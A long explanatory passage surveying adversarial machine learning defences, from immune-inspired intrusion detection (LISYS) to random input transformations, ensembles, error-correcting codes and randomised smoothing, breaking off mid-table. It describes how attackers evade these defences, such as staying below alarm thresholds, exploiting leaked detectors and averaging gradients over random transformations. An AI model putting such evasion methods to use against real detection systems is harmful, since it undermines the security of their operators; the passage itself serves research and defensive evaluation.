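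After probation, a detector must accumulate about ten matches before it raises an alarm, and its count falls by roughly one a day. When several detectors on a computer start to match, that computer's threshold drops, which helps it detect attacks from many sources at once. A human operator has a day to confirm each alarm. If the operator does, the detector can become a long-lived memory detector that needs only one match in future; otherwise the system deletes it. Other detectors last about 14 days on average, so the gaps in coverage keep moving.

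Hofmeyr and Forrest recorded 2.3 million connections on a university network over 50 days. They removed traffic to web and file-transfer servers, which strangers contact all the time. This left 1.5 million connections, of which only about 3,900 were distinct. The seven intrusions came from the same network. Most were probes for vulnerable services, and in at least one the intruder had taken over a computer.

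Over 30 simulated runs, LISYS detected all seven intrusions and raised 1.76 false alarms a day. It flagged at least 44% of the abnormal connections in each intrusion. These attacks suited the system because a scan contacts many computers and services that nobody normally uses together. LISYS could not have seen an attack on a web server or one carried out inside a normal-looking connection.

In a separate experiment, Hofmeyr and Forrest tested LISYS on abnormal connections that looked more like normal ones. They generated 1,000 random connections between computers inside the network, and LISYS detected 25% of them on first exposure. When they repeated the same connections 20 days later, memory detectors helped raise this to 75%. The 25% figure is more relevant to new attacks. Using different encodings on different computers improved detection by up to a factor of three when the abnormal connections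 resembled normal ones.

### A second test, against a simple list

Glickman and colleagues tried LISYS on 62 days of traffic from a smaller network behind a firewall. They kept the normal traffic in its original order, whereas Hofmeyr and Forrest had drawn theirs at random from the recorded connections. This made the test harder, because harmless but unusual connections also come in bursts, which LISYS looks for. They lengthened the probation period to 20 days and raised the alarm threshold from 10 matches to 100. They then inserted five attacks, a day apart, and ran the simulation 120 times.

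| Attack | Attack packets | Runs in which LISYS flagged at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the firewall | 12 | 1 of 120 |
| Probe for particular services | 27 | 99 of 120 |
| Probe for remote login (SSH) | 56 | 83 of 120 |
| Denial of service | 284 | 119 of 120 |
| Attack on file transfer (FTP) | 576 | 109 of 120 |

LISYS flagged 61.4% of all attack packets on average, with 4.1 false alarms a day. It probably failed to detect the firewall attack because of its high threshold, since 12 packets can add at most 12 matches to any one detector. The order of the attacks may have helped it detect the 27-packet probe. Detectors kept their counts after an alarm and lost only about one match a day, so an earlier attack could leave them close to the threshold when the next one began. The five attacks are therefore not independent tests. The team also adjusted the settings on the data they used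 for the results, which may have inflated the figures somewhat.

For comparison, Glickman and colleagues built a much simpler detector that stored every connection from the first 30 days and flagged any others. It caught 97.7% of attack packets, far more than LISYS, but raised 101.7 false alarms a day. A detector can easily catch new attacks by flagging everything new, but it is hard to avoid flagging harmless new connections as well. When the team added operator feedback and a looser matching rule, the simple detector caught 80% to 98% of attack packets with about 20 false alarms a day. LISYS was better only for users who could not tolerate about 20 false alarms a day.

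The team also removed parts of LISYS to see which mattered. Giving all 50 computers the same encoding, which removed the remedy for holes, made no significant difference to average detection or false alarms, although results varied more between runs. Glickman and colleagues suggest that the attacks may not have reached the limits of a single encoding, or that each computer had too few detectors for those limits to matter.

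### Does the method scale?

The 49-bit description reduces the computation LISYS needs, but it leaves out most of what happens on a network. Kim and Bentley, in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, described each connection in much more detail, which made the strings longer. Each detector took about 70 seconds to generate, so a set of 1,000 took around 20 hours. These sets caught less than 16% of each of the five kinds of abnormal traffic in the test and flagged 12.6% of normal traffic. Kim and Bentley calculated that catching 80% of the abnormal traffic in a sample lasting 15 to 20 minutes would take about 644 million detectors, which their computer would need about 1,429 years to generate.

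Their results also suggest that more detectors might not have solved the problem. On the first set of intrusions, 100 detectors caught 9.5% and 1,000 caught 14.2%. If the detectors had failed independently, 1,000 would have caught about 63%. Their failures again seem to have been correlated, with most of the additional detectors matching what the others already matched.

Kim and Bentley concluded that negative selection should only weed out harmful detectors, while a process modelled on clonal selection breeds good ones, which is closer to how the body divides the work. In defence of negative selection, Esponda and colleagues note that Kim and Bentley's experiment used a larger alphabet, shorter strings and more general matching than LISYS, and they cite a reply by Balthrop and colleagues that mainly blames these settings. They also point to a system by Williams and colleagues that produced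 good results on a wider range of traffic. That system used a genetic algorithm to broaden its detectors after negative selection, so its success supports Kim and Bentley's conclusion as much as it answers their criticism.

Other researchers represented data as points in a space of measurements instead of strings, and made each detector a sphere that catches any point inside it. Stibor (2006), in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*, began his doctorate hoping to build a practical intrusion detector this way and ended by rejecting negative selection altogether. One of his reasons was that spheres work badly when there are many measurements. The largest circle that fits in a square covers 79% of it, but the largest sphere that fits in a cube fills only 0.25% of it in ten dimensions and about one part in 40 million in 20. Large spheres may therefore cover very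 little of the space outside the normal data. Later versions let the spheres vary in size so that fewer are needed, but Stibor examined this variant too and still rejected the method.

He also complained that published work compared versions of negative selection only with each other, not with established methods from statistics or machine learning. Glickman and colleagues are a partial exception, since their simple list is a form of nearest-neighbour classifier, a standard method that judges a new case by the most similar stored one. Stibor compared negative selection with two one-class methods, which learn from normal examples alone, and found it unsatisfactory. One method estimates how densely normal examples lie around a new point, and the other draws a boundary around the normal examples.

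Negative selection still has one practical advantage in that its work is easy to divide between computers. A computer that holds only part of a list of normal connections must consult the others before it can call a connection abnormal. With negative detectors, a match on any one computer is enough to flag a connection, and losing a computer reduces coverage without adding false alarms. This helps most on networks where every computer sees all the traffic, which were already becoming less common when Glickman and colleagues wrote.

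### Random changes and chosen ones

The 84.3% in the original experiment is an average over random changes to a file, whereas an attacker chooses the change. In the example with 250 strings and r = 11, a random string lands in a hole about once in 1.6 million tries. But someone who has a copy of the file and knows the matching rule can find the 2,649 holes. Any of them will escape every detector on every computer that uses the same rule.

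The other gaps depend on which detectors the random draw produced. They are harder to exploit because the defender can keep the detectors secret and replace them. If the detectors leak, however, the attacker can run the defender's efficient algorithm for generating detectors on them. The algorithm finds strings that match nothing in a given collection, which is how it produces detectors from the protected file, so it would produce strings that none of the leaked detectors can catch.

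An undetectable string is useful to an attacker only if it does some harm. Forrest and colleagues recognised that a virus built entirely from the protected program's own segments would escape detection, but they thought writing one would be very difficult, and their experiments did not include one. They proposed cutting the file into segments of a different length on each computer, so that fewer segments would be normal on every computer and available to the virus.

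Hofmeyr and Forrest themselves describe a simpler way to evade LISYS. An attacker can make fewer abnormal connections than the alarm threshold, or space them out so that the match count drops before the next one. Lowering the threshold would make this harder but would cause more false alarms. Glickman and colleagues held false alarms to about four a day partly by using a threshold of 100 matches, which also sets roughly how much a patient attacker can do unnoticed.

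## Do random combinations of input transformations stop attacks?

Random combinations of input transformations stop attackers who ignore them and slow down attackers who account for them. But in the strictest tests, they have protected image classifiers less well than adversarial training. Part of their appeal is that, unlike a leaked set of detectors, one random selection of BaRT's transformations is of little use to an attacker, because BaRT makes a new selection for each picture.

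### How BaRT works

BaRT's 25 transformations fall into ten groups. Five groups contain one transformation each: reducing the number of colours, JPEG compression, swirling the picture around a point, adding noise, and disturbing the picture's frequencies. The other 20 belong to groups for zooming, colour, contrast, greyscale and denoising. Each transformation also has random settings. For example, JPEG quality can range from 55 to 95 out of 100, and a swirl has a random centre, radius and strength.

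BaRT takes at most one transformation from each group, which leaves about 2.4 billion ordered sequences of ten. Choosing freely from all 25 transformations would allow 12 trillion. The random settings multiply both figures many times.

The transformations distort pictures enough to confuse an ordinary classifier, so the classifier has to train on transformed pictures too. Mucsányi and colleagues say this adds roughly as much computation as ordinary data augmentation, where a model trains on flipped or cropped copies of its pictures. Adversarial training takes far more computation because it runs an attack at every training step.

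NVIDIA's article gives these results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In "top five" scoring, an answer is correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Top five under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no defence | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet50, BaRT with 5 transformations | 65% | 16% | 51% |
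| ResNet50, BaRT with 10 transformations | 65% | 36% | 57% |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% | 5.5% |

Raff and colleagues describe this as an improvement of up to 24 times over earlier work (36% divided by 1.5%). The comparison makes BaRT look better than it should, because the Inception model had trained against a weak single-step attack, whereas the test attack took many steps. The 1.5% is therefore a poor guide to what adversarial training can do. BaRT looked even stronger against targeted attacks, in which the attacker needs one particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. None of these attacks succeeded when BaRT used ten transformations.

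### Attacking the average

Researchers had broken simpler defences of this kind by 2019. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2018) attributes the strength of its best transformations to their randomness and to steps with no usable gradient. Later that year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner cut the accuracy of such defences to 0%, according to Mucsányi and colleagues. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that adaptive attacks also defeated all three randomised defences it examined.

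These attacks combine two techniques. The first, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), handles steps such as JPEG compression, which rounds numbers and so gives the attacker no gradient to follow. The attacker runs the real step forwards, but computes the gradient through a smooth approximation of it, or as if the step had left the picture unchanged.

The second technique, expectation over transformation (EoT), deals with randomness by looking for a change that raises the loss on average over all the sequences. This is feasible because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

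∇ E[ loss(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ loss(f(t(x)), y) ]

Here t is a random sequence of transformations, f is the classifier, and E is the average over draws of t. The attacker can estimate the right-hand side by drawing m sequences and averaging their gradients. If the gradients of single draws vary around the true average with standard deviation σ, the estimate has a typical error of

σ / √m

This expression does not include the number of possible sequences. Similarly, the precision of an opinion poll depends on how many people it reaches and how much they disagree, and hardly at all on the size of the country.

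Applying five of 25 transformations in order allows 6,375,600 configurations if the choice is free. An attacker who draws 100 at random covers at most 0.0016% of them, but the resulting estimate has a tenth of the error of a single draw. Adding a 26th transformation would raise the number of configurations by 24%, but it would make the attacker's estimate worse only if it also raised σ.

Attacks on pixels often use only the sign of the gradient to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel. Suppose the average gradient for some pixel is μ, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5μ. One draw gives the right sign 58% of the time, the average of 25 draws does so 84% of the time, and the average of 100 does so 98% of the time.

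An attacker who estimates the average well can still fail, because there may be no single change that works against most sequences. In that case the defence is strong and the attacker's gradients will look like noise. But they will also look like noise if such a change exists and the attacker is estimating the gradients badly.

BaRT's designers believed the first explanation. In a test with five transformations, they increased the attack from 40 steps to 520, and accuracy fell only from 19.4% to 18.3%. With ten transformations, successive steps of the attack pointed in almost unrelated directions, which they took as evidence that no single change to the input could work against so many different transformations. The 2022 re-evaluation supports the second explanation.

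### Why the first test was too weak

Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT with 26 transformations, ten of them per picture, and tested it on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. Pixels could change by up to 16/255 of the brightness range. The team kept the defence fixed and varied only the way the attacker computed gradients:

| How the attacker computed gradients | Accuracy under attack |
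|---|---|
| Through imitation networks, as in the original test | 52.3% |
| As if each transformation changed nothing | 36.5% |
| Exactly where possible, through imitation networks elsewhere | 25.2% |

Accuracy without any attack was 88.1%. The original attack was weaker than one that simply ignored the transformations. Imagenette is much easier than the full ImageNet, so these figures cannot be used to correct BaRT's 36%, but they show that the original attack could miss about half of the achievable drop in accuracy.

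The imitation networks reproduced the transformed pictures fairly closely, but their gradients were less accurate. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while cropping and enlarging a picture 224 pixels wide can move its contents much further. The networks had also learned from unaltered pictures, but during the attack they received pictures that other transformations had already changed. In a chain of ten transformations, one bad gradient can spoil the whole estimate.

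Sitawarin and colleagues recommend building such defences only from transformations with usable gradients, even though this may seem to help the attacker. Without them, nobody can tell whether the defence is strong or merely hard to test.

### A stronger attack on a better defence

BaRT's weakness could have come from a poor choice of transformations, so the team also tuned their own version. An automated search adjusted how strongly and how often each transformation applied, to improve accuracy under attack. The final version for Imagenette draws 14 transformations from 18 types and averages the model's predictions over 20 randomly transformed copies of each picture. This is the defence whose accuracy fell from 70.79% under the standard EoT attack to 6.34% under the team's own attack.

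The new attack succeeded mostly because it made the attacker's gradients less noisy. It averages the model's raw scores over several random draws of the transformations and then computes the loss, whereas the older method computes a loss for each draw and averages those. It gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, because these vary less between draws. It also carries over part of its direction from earlier steps, so that random errors partly cancel. Without this carry-over, the attack reduced accuracy only to 51%.

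A smaller experiment bears on whether counting configurations is useful. Most of BaRT's configurations come from shuffling the order of its transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues reran the standard attack but used the same order for all the draws within each step, which makes the estimated gradient slightly wrong on average but less noisy. Accuracy fell from 70.79% to 51.44%, although the defence still shuffled as before. Much of the apparent benefit of shuffling had come from making the attack's gradient estimates noisy, and a trivial change to the attack removed that benefit.

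The comparison with adversarial training depends on the pictures:

| Defence | Imagenette, no attack | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| The same with adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training alone | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |

Random transformations gave real protection on CIFAR-10, where the limit on pixel changes was 8/255, though less than adversarial training did. They gave very little on Imagenette. Combining them with adversarial training did not help much there, probably because the model was trained on weak attacks. The attack needs more than a thousand steps to reach full strength, and the team could run only 50 per training picture.

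*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites 29% accuracy for BaRT on CIFAR-10 under a customised attack, and counts it among the few defences that had held up. That judgement is fair given how many defences fell to zero accuracy, but 29% is less impressive compared with the 45% that adversarial training reached with a single fixed model.

### Attackers who cannot see inside

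All these attackers could read the model's weights, but many real attackers can only submit pictures and read the answers. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested BaRT against this kind of attacker. The attacker asks the defended model to label pictures, trains a substitute model on those labels, uses ordinary gradients to attack the substitute, and then submits the altered pictures to the defended model. The paper varied the attacker's share of the original training data from 1% to 100%.

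On CIFAR-10, BaRT improved accuracy under attack by at least 12 percentage points when the attacker had all the training data. Against attackers with less data, versions with one, four or seven transformations did about as well as no defence, and the version with ten usually did worse. The ten-transformation version classified only about 48% of pictures correctly even without an attack, a loss of more than 40 points. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so they can lose little detail before they become hard to classify.

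BaRT did better on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. One of the best versions used six transformations and gained more than 25 points under attack, but lost 15 points on ordinary pictures. Using eight transformations allowed more configurations but gave no better protection, and lost about 21 points on ordinary pictures. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose transformations separately for each kind of picture. This makes BaRT less like a general stock of parts that can be recombined to meet any threat.

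### Disagreement matters more than number

If the attacker's task depends on how much the gradients of different configurations agree, a defender could try to reduce the agreement directly. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, do this with only four small filters, which they place in front of an existing classifier. They define the agreement between two filters as

Γ = ( gᵢ · gⱼ / (|gᵢ| |gⱼ|) )²

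where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the loss through each filter. Γ is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, so it is 1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. Training pushes the filters towards low agreement while keeping the classifier's answers correct.

DRIFT kept 74.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on a network that classified 84.66% of unattacked pictures correctly. The attacker in that test could read the classifier but did not know about the filters. Guesmi and Shafique report that DRIFT also did better than earlier random defences under adaptive attacks. This suggests that four dissimilar filters can protect better than billions of mostly similar sequences.

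A better-designed attack might still defeat DRIFT. Guesmi and Shafique prove that low agreement limits how well an attack on one filter transfers to the others, but an EoT attacker targets all the filters together. If four gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a step along their average still affects each filter half as much as a step of the same length aimed at that filter alone. The gradients would have to cancel to block the attacker completely, and DRIFT's training does not aim for that. The training also includes attacked pictures, so adversarial training may account for part of the gain. The training and the first round of tests allowed pixel changes of only 4/255, a quarter of the limit that Sitawarin and colleagues used on Imagenette.

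Other recent tests are less demanding. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) tests a defence that averages a model's output over five randomly rescaled and blurred copies of a scan. The paper uses attack images made for the undefended model, on the grounds that a real attacker might not know about the defence.

Some attacks do not use the fine pixel noise that most of these transformations are good at disturbing. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes an attack on face classifiers that applies a mask of coarse colour and brightness changes to regions of the face. Fixed versions of four common transformations (a small shift, a blur, JPEG compression and a change in brightness) had little effect on it. According to the paper, light randomisation alone is unlikely to stop the attack. The paper does not test stronger random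 schedules.

### What randomness can still do

Randomness does make attacks require more computation. The attacks on BaRT in 2019 took almost a year of computing time on one of NVIDIA's DGX machines, according to NVIDIA. Sitawarin and colleagues report that ten steps are enough to attack an ordinary model at close to full strength, while their attack on random transformations needs over 1,000 steps with ten draws in each. That is about 1,000 times as many gradient calculations. The extra computation protects low-value targets better than valuable ones, and it shrinks whenever somebody invents a more efficient attack.

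Random answers also disrupt attackers who rely only on queries. These attackers make small changes to an input and watch how the output changes, but fresh noise hides the effect. Mahmood and colleagues left these attacks out of their study because the attacks perform poorly against even slight randomisation.

However, the randomness may help an attacker who can keep trying. If a changed picture fools the model on 30% of random draws, submitting it ten times gives a 97% chance of at least one success. A fixed model that resisted the same picture once would resist it every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) makes this point and finds that defences often keep their robustness without the randomness. It recommends avoiding randomness where possible and testing a fixed version alongside any random one. The standard tests of BaRT and its successors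 average over draws, so they do not measure the risk from repeated attempts.

A defence can use a secret key instead of fresh randomness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) passes files through one round of a modified encryption algorithm before the detector reads them. An attacker without the key cannot easily build a substitute model that processes files the same way, and far fewer attacks transferred from substitutes to the real detector. The paper does not claim that the defence stops every transferred attack.

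Randomness can even support a mathematical guarantee, through a method called randomised smoothing. The defender adds bell-curve noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most copies must keep their labels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made this exact in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation s and the most common label has probability p, above one half, then no change shorter than

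R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.

With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. An attacker could use all of that to change one pixel a great deal. If the change is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, each value changes by about 0.4/255, which is less than one step of brightness on an ordinary screen.

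The defender also has to estimate p by sampling. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, which gives R = 0.375. Raising R to 0.95 requires 100,000 copies, all with the same label. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes guaranteed defences, including this one, as often impractical because of the computation they require.

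Smoothing's guarantee depends on a single type of noise whose effect can be calculated, not on a large stock of transformations. Guesmi and Shafique list smoothing among the defences that collapse under adaptive attack, but within the radius R an attack can succeed only if the sampling is unlucky. Smoothing guarantees nothing outside that radius, and even a slight rotation usually changes a picture's pixel values by much more than R.

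## Do groups of different models or filters miss fewer attacks?

A group of models or filters usually stops more attacks than any one of its members if the members miss different attacks. In tests on image classifiers, the gain was often large against attackers who ignored the defence. It was much smaller against attackers who targeted the whole group, unless the members were well separated or had trained on attacks.

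### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose five filters check every input, and the system blocks an input if any of them flags it. Each filter misses 20% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks beat every filter, while each filter still misses 20% overall. Each filter must then miss a share q of the other 95% of attacks, where

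0.05 + 0.95q = 0.20

This gives q = 15.8%. If the misses among those other attacks are independent, the five filters together miss 0.05 + 0.95q⁵, or 5.01%. That is more than 150 times the first figure, although testing each filter alone would show a 20% miss rate in both cases. Two filters would miss 7.4% and three 5.4%, but even a hundred would still miss at least 5%.

Testing the filters in pairs helps, but it doesn't establish whether some group of attacks beats every filter. In this example, the correlation between any two filters is only 0.21, which could also arise if attacks varied smoothly in difficulty and no group beat every filter. If difficulty followed a beta distribution, one standard model of this kind, five filters would miss 1.2% of attacks, and adding more would keep reducing that share.

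If any one filter can block an input, their false alarms add up, so five filters that each flag 1% of harmless inputs may together flag nearly 5%. A majority vote avoids this, but it would miss 5.8% of attacks even if the filters failed independently.

All these figures are based on the assumption that attacks are random draws from a fixed pool, but an attacker who knows the filters can search for the 5% that get past all of them.

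### Three combined defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one when the attacker knows about all of them. They took 100 test pictures and kept those the classifier labelled correctly. They then searched for a small change to each that would produce a wrong label without alerting the defence. They measured the length of each change the same way as for randomised smoothing.

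The first combination, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's predictions for the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. If the predictions differ too much, the system treats the picture as an attack. Its designers chose the two alterations to complement each other, because reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. They reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers who ignored the defence.

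The second combination has one general classifier and 20 specialists, each of which covers only some of the ten classes. An attack should make these classifiers disagree. The third combination runs three separately published attack detectors and rejects a picture if any of them flags it.

He and colleagues defeated all three. The table gives the average length of the changes they needed.

| Combination | Pictures | No defence | Colour reduction alone | Combination |
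|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| General classifier and specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The combinations made attacks harder by forcing larger changes, but on CIFAR-10 people still could not see them. The 0.60 for feature squeezing looks odd because it is lower than the figure for colour reduction, one of its parts. A picture that gets past the combination will nearly always also fool the classifier on the copy with fewer colours. The search against colour reduction alone therefore probably missed some smaller changes, so all the lengths in the table are best read as upper limits.

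The three detectors often missed the same attacks. Of the attacks designed only against Gong and colleagues' detector, 96% also fooled Feinman and colleagues' detector, and 43% fooled Metzen and colleagues' detector. Attacks designed against Feinman's detector fooled the other two only about 20% of the time. Adding Feinman's detector to either of the others would therefore stop few extra attacks, even though it uses a different method from theirs, measuring how unusual the network's internal activity is.

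### Why attacks carry over between models

An attack on one model often works on another that somebody trained separately. The gradients of the two models explain when this happens. If an attacker makes a small change of length ε in the direction that most increases model A's loss, model B's loss rises by about

ε × |g_B| × cos θ

where g_B is B's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attack aimed directly at B would raise its loss by ε × |g_B|, so cos θ is the fraction of the damage that carries over.

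If the two gradients were unrelated, this fraction would typically be only about 2%, because a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically about 1/√3072. Attacks that often carry over therefore suggest that the models depend on some of the same patterns in the pictures. This is plausible for models trained on the same task and data, especially if they also have the same design.

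*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* found that attacks on CIFAR-10 carried over between defences 21.62% of the time on average. Similar designs shared more failures. Attacks on one vision transformer, a network that compares patches of a picture with each other, cut accuracy to 21.7% in another defence that includes a vision transformer. A network of the older convolutional type kept 86% accuracy against the same attacks. The pattern had exceptions, since versions of BaRT without a transformer fell to between 52% and 56%.

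Designers can also train the members of a group to differ. One method rewards them for disagreeing about which wrong answers are most likely. Another penalises them when their gradients point in similar directions, as DRIFT does with its filters. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts* reports that early ensembles of this kind did not withstand later attacks, because examples that fooled one member still fooled others too often.

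Even perfect diversity of this type has a limit, as it did for DRIFT's four filters. If k models have perpendicular gradients of equal length, a change that fools all of them needs to be only √k times as long as a change aimed at one. In the attack by He and colleagues, ten specialists and the general classifier had to agree on whichever wrong label the attacker chose, so perpendicular gradients would have required changes roughly √11, or 3.3, times as long. The measured changes were only 1.8 times as long, and part of that increase probably came from the harder task of producing a chosen wrong label. The classifiers therefore seem to have shared much of their weakness.

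### Would many more members help?

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argue in *ATHENA* that earlier groups failed because they were too small. Their framework combines many weak defences, each a classifier trained on pictures altered in one way, such as by rotation, shifting or noise removal. It takes a vote or averages their outputs. The team built 72 of these defences for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes.

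Combining many weak defences helped against attacks designed for an undefended model. In one test on CIFAR-100, a weak defence picked at random made errors on 52.25% of attacked pictures and an adversarially trained model on 50.4%. Averaging the outputs of all 22 weak defences gave errors on 34.64%, even though more than two thirds of them did worse on their own than the adversarially trained model. Groups that mixed several kinds of alteration usually did better than groups that used only rotations or only shifts.

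Meng and colleagues measure diversity as

ψ = minᵢ |Sᵢ| − |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … |

where Sᵢ is the set of pictures that member i classifies correctly. The score is high if even the weakest member gets many pictures right but few pictures are easy for everyone. They found that larger groups tended to be more diverse and that the worst groups improved as they grew. Part of the rise in diversity is built into the formula, because the set of pictures that every member gets right can only shrink when another member joins.

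In another test, the attacker knew all 22 members and attacked them one after another, adding changes to the same picture until enough members gave a wrong answer. When the total change could be at most 5% as long as the picture (using the same measure of length), 7.4% of attacks succeeded. With a limit of 27.5%, 71.8% succeeded, and on average 18 of the 22 members got each attacked picture wrong. Producing one of these pictures took 34 seconds, about 170 times as long as attacking an undefended model.

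These results show that ATHENA makes attacks slower and more visible. They don't show how small a change could fool it, because the attacker used a simple one-step method on each member instead of searching for one change that fooled all the members. Meng and colleagues also tried an attack on the average of the members. It worked better as the attacker learned about more of them, without needing larger changes.

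The ATHENA paper suggests adding a detector, which in a test on MNIST caught 89.8% of the attacks by someone who knew every member of the group. But this detector, Feinman's, missed more than 90% of the attacks that He and colleagues had designed for other detectors. The attacks on ATHENA weren't designed to avoid it either, so the 89.8% is weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knows it is there.

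### Codes that correct errors

Error-correcting output codes give the members of a group different questions instead of different pictures. Each class receives a codeword, a string of bits, and each classifier predicts one bit. For example, one classifier might separate cats, ships and lorries from everything else, while another separates cats, birds and frogs. The system then picks the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted string. If any two codewords differ in at least d positions, the system can correct up to

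⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

wrong bits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 16 bits and d = 8, it can correct three, so an attacker has to change at least four.

Error-correcting output codes looked very effective at first. Verma and Swami's 2019 version kept 57.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but Tramèr and colleagues later cut this to less than 5%. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, explain that calculations at the end of the network had hidden the useful gradients from standard attacks, while the successful attack worked on the bits directly. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, found that an attack designed for the codes succeeded 98.6% of the time, compared with 29% in the original tests, even though it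 had to produce a particular wrong label.

The bits in Verma and Swami's version were less independent than the theory assumes, because groups of four classifiers shared most of their layers. Philippon and Gagné varied the amount of sharing and ran several attacks on each version. The table gives the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by up to 0.031, or about 8/255.

| What the classifiers share | 16 classifiers | 32 classifiers |
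|---|---|---|
| Groups of four share most layers | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Pairs share most layers | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| Nothing | 26.4% | 25.0% |

Separating the classifiers raised accuracy from 1.4% to 26.4%. Doubling their number without separating them raised it only to 3.3%, and doubling their number once they were fully separate did not help. Accuracy fell to about 0% for an ordinary group of 16 separate networks all trained to name the class directly, so using separate networks was not enough unless they also answered different questions.

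The 26.4% may still be too high, because Zhang and colleagues broke codes that also used a separate network for each bit, and Philippon and Gagné did not test their models against that attack. The two teams' networks and training differ, so their results do not directly contradict each other. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) adds diversity training to the codes and reports up to 17.4 percentage points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than Verma and Swami's method. The comparison is weak because the accuracy of Verma and Swami's method fell so far once attackers adapted.

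### Training the members on attacks

Adversarial training helps groups much more than combination alone. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, tested single networks and pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and an attack of 500 steps:

| Defence | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks, averaged | 2% |
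| One network with adversarial training | 44% |
| One network of twice the size with adversarial training | 47% |
| Two networks with separate adversarial training, averaged | 47% |
| Two networks with joint adversarial training | 52% |

Most of the protection came from training on attacks. Averaging two separately trained networks added three points, which was no better than making one network larger. Training the two networks jointly, with each attack targeting their average, added eight points.

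Grefenstette and colleagues also separately tested the members of a group of four networks that they had trained jointly. Individually, the networks classified between 49% and 79% of ordinary pictures correctly, and between 24% and 44% under attack. The group as a whole classified about 88% and 50% correctly. Joint training seems to have produced specialised networks that were inaccurate alone but compensated for each other's errors.

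For output codes, Philippon and Gagné instead recommend attacking each classifier separately during training. An attack on the whole group may need to change only four of the 16 bits, so most of the classifiers would train on pictures that had not fooled them. The best method therefore depends on how the group combines its answers. In both cases, the training attacks make the same kind of pixel changes as the test attacks, so these gains are against foreseen attacks.

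### Changing the members at random

A group can also change which members are active so that an attacker cannot prepare for a fixed target, an approach called moving target defence. *Combinatorial Boosting of Classifiers for Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2021) produces many different classifiers and combinations of them without training each from scratch. It reports that accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 90–95% for a network intrusion detector, and from 0% to about 85% for an image classifier.

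A large number of combinations is again little evidence that a system will catch attacks that most of its members miss. Suppose a system has ten intrusion detectors, activates five at a time and raises an alarm if at least three of those five flag an attack. An attack that evades eight of the ten detectors will evade all 252 possible groups of five, because at most two active detectors can flag it. Changing the active detectors helps when an attack evades only a few of the ten, or when the attacker is sending queries to learn about the current group.

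*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts* asks how often a system should use each defence. Its method, GaME, treats the problem as a game in which the defender chooses a defence and the attacker chooses an attack, neither seeing the other's choice. Let r(d, a) be the accuracy of defence d against attack a, and let λ(d) be the probability of using d. The defender looks for the probabilities that give

max over λ of [ min over a of Σ_d λ(d) r(d, a) ]

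This is the highest accuracy the defender can guarantee against every attack on the list. A computer can find it quickly with linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form.

Two of the defences on CIFAR-10 show how this works. One is a convolutional network with adversarial training, and the other is BaRT with five transformations. Their accuracy was:

| Target of the attack | Adversarially trained network | BaRT |
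|---|---|---|
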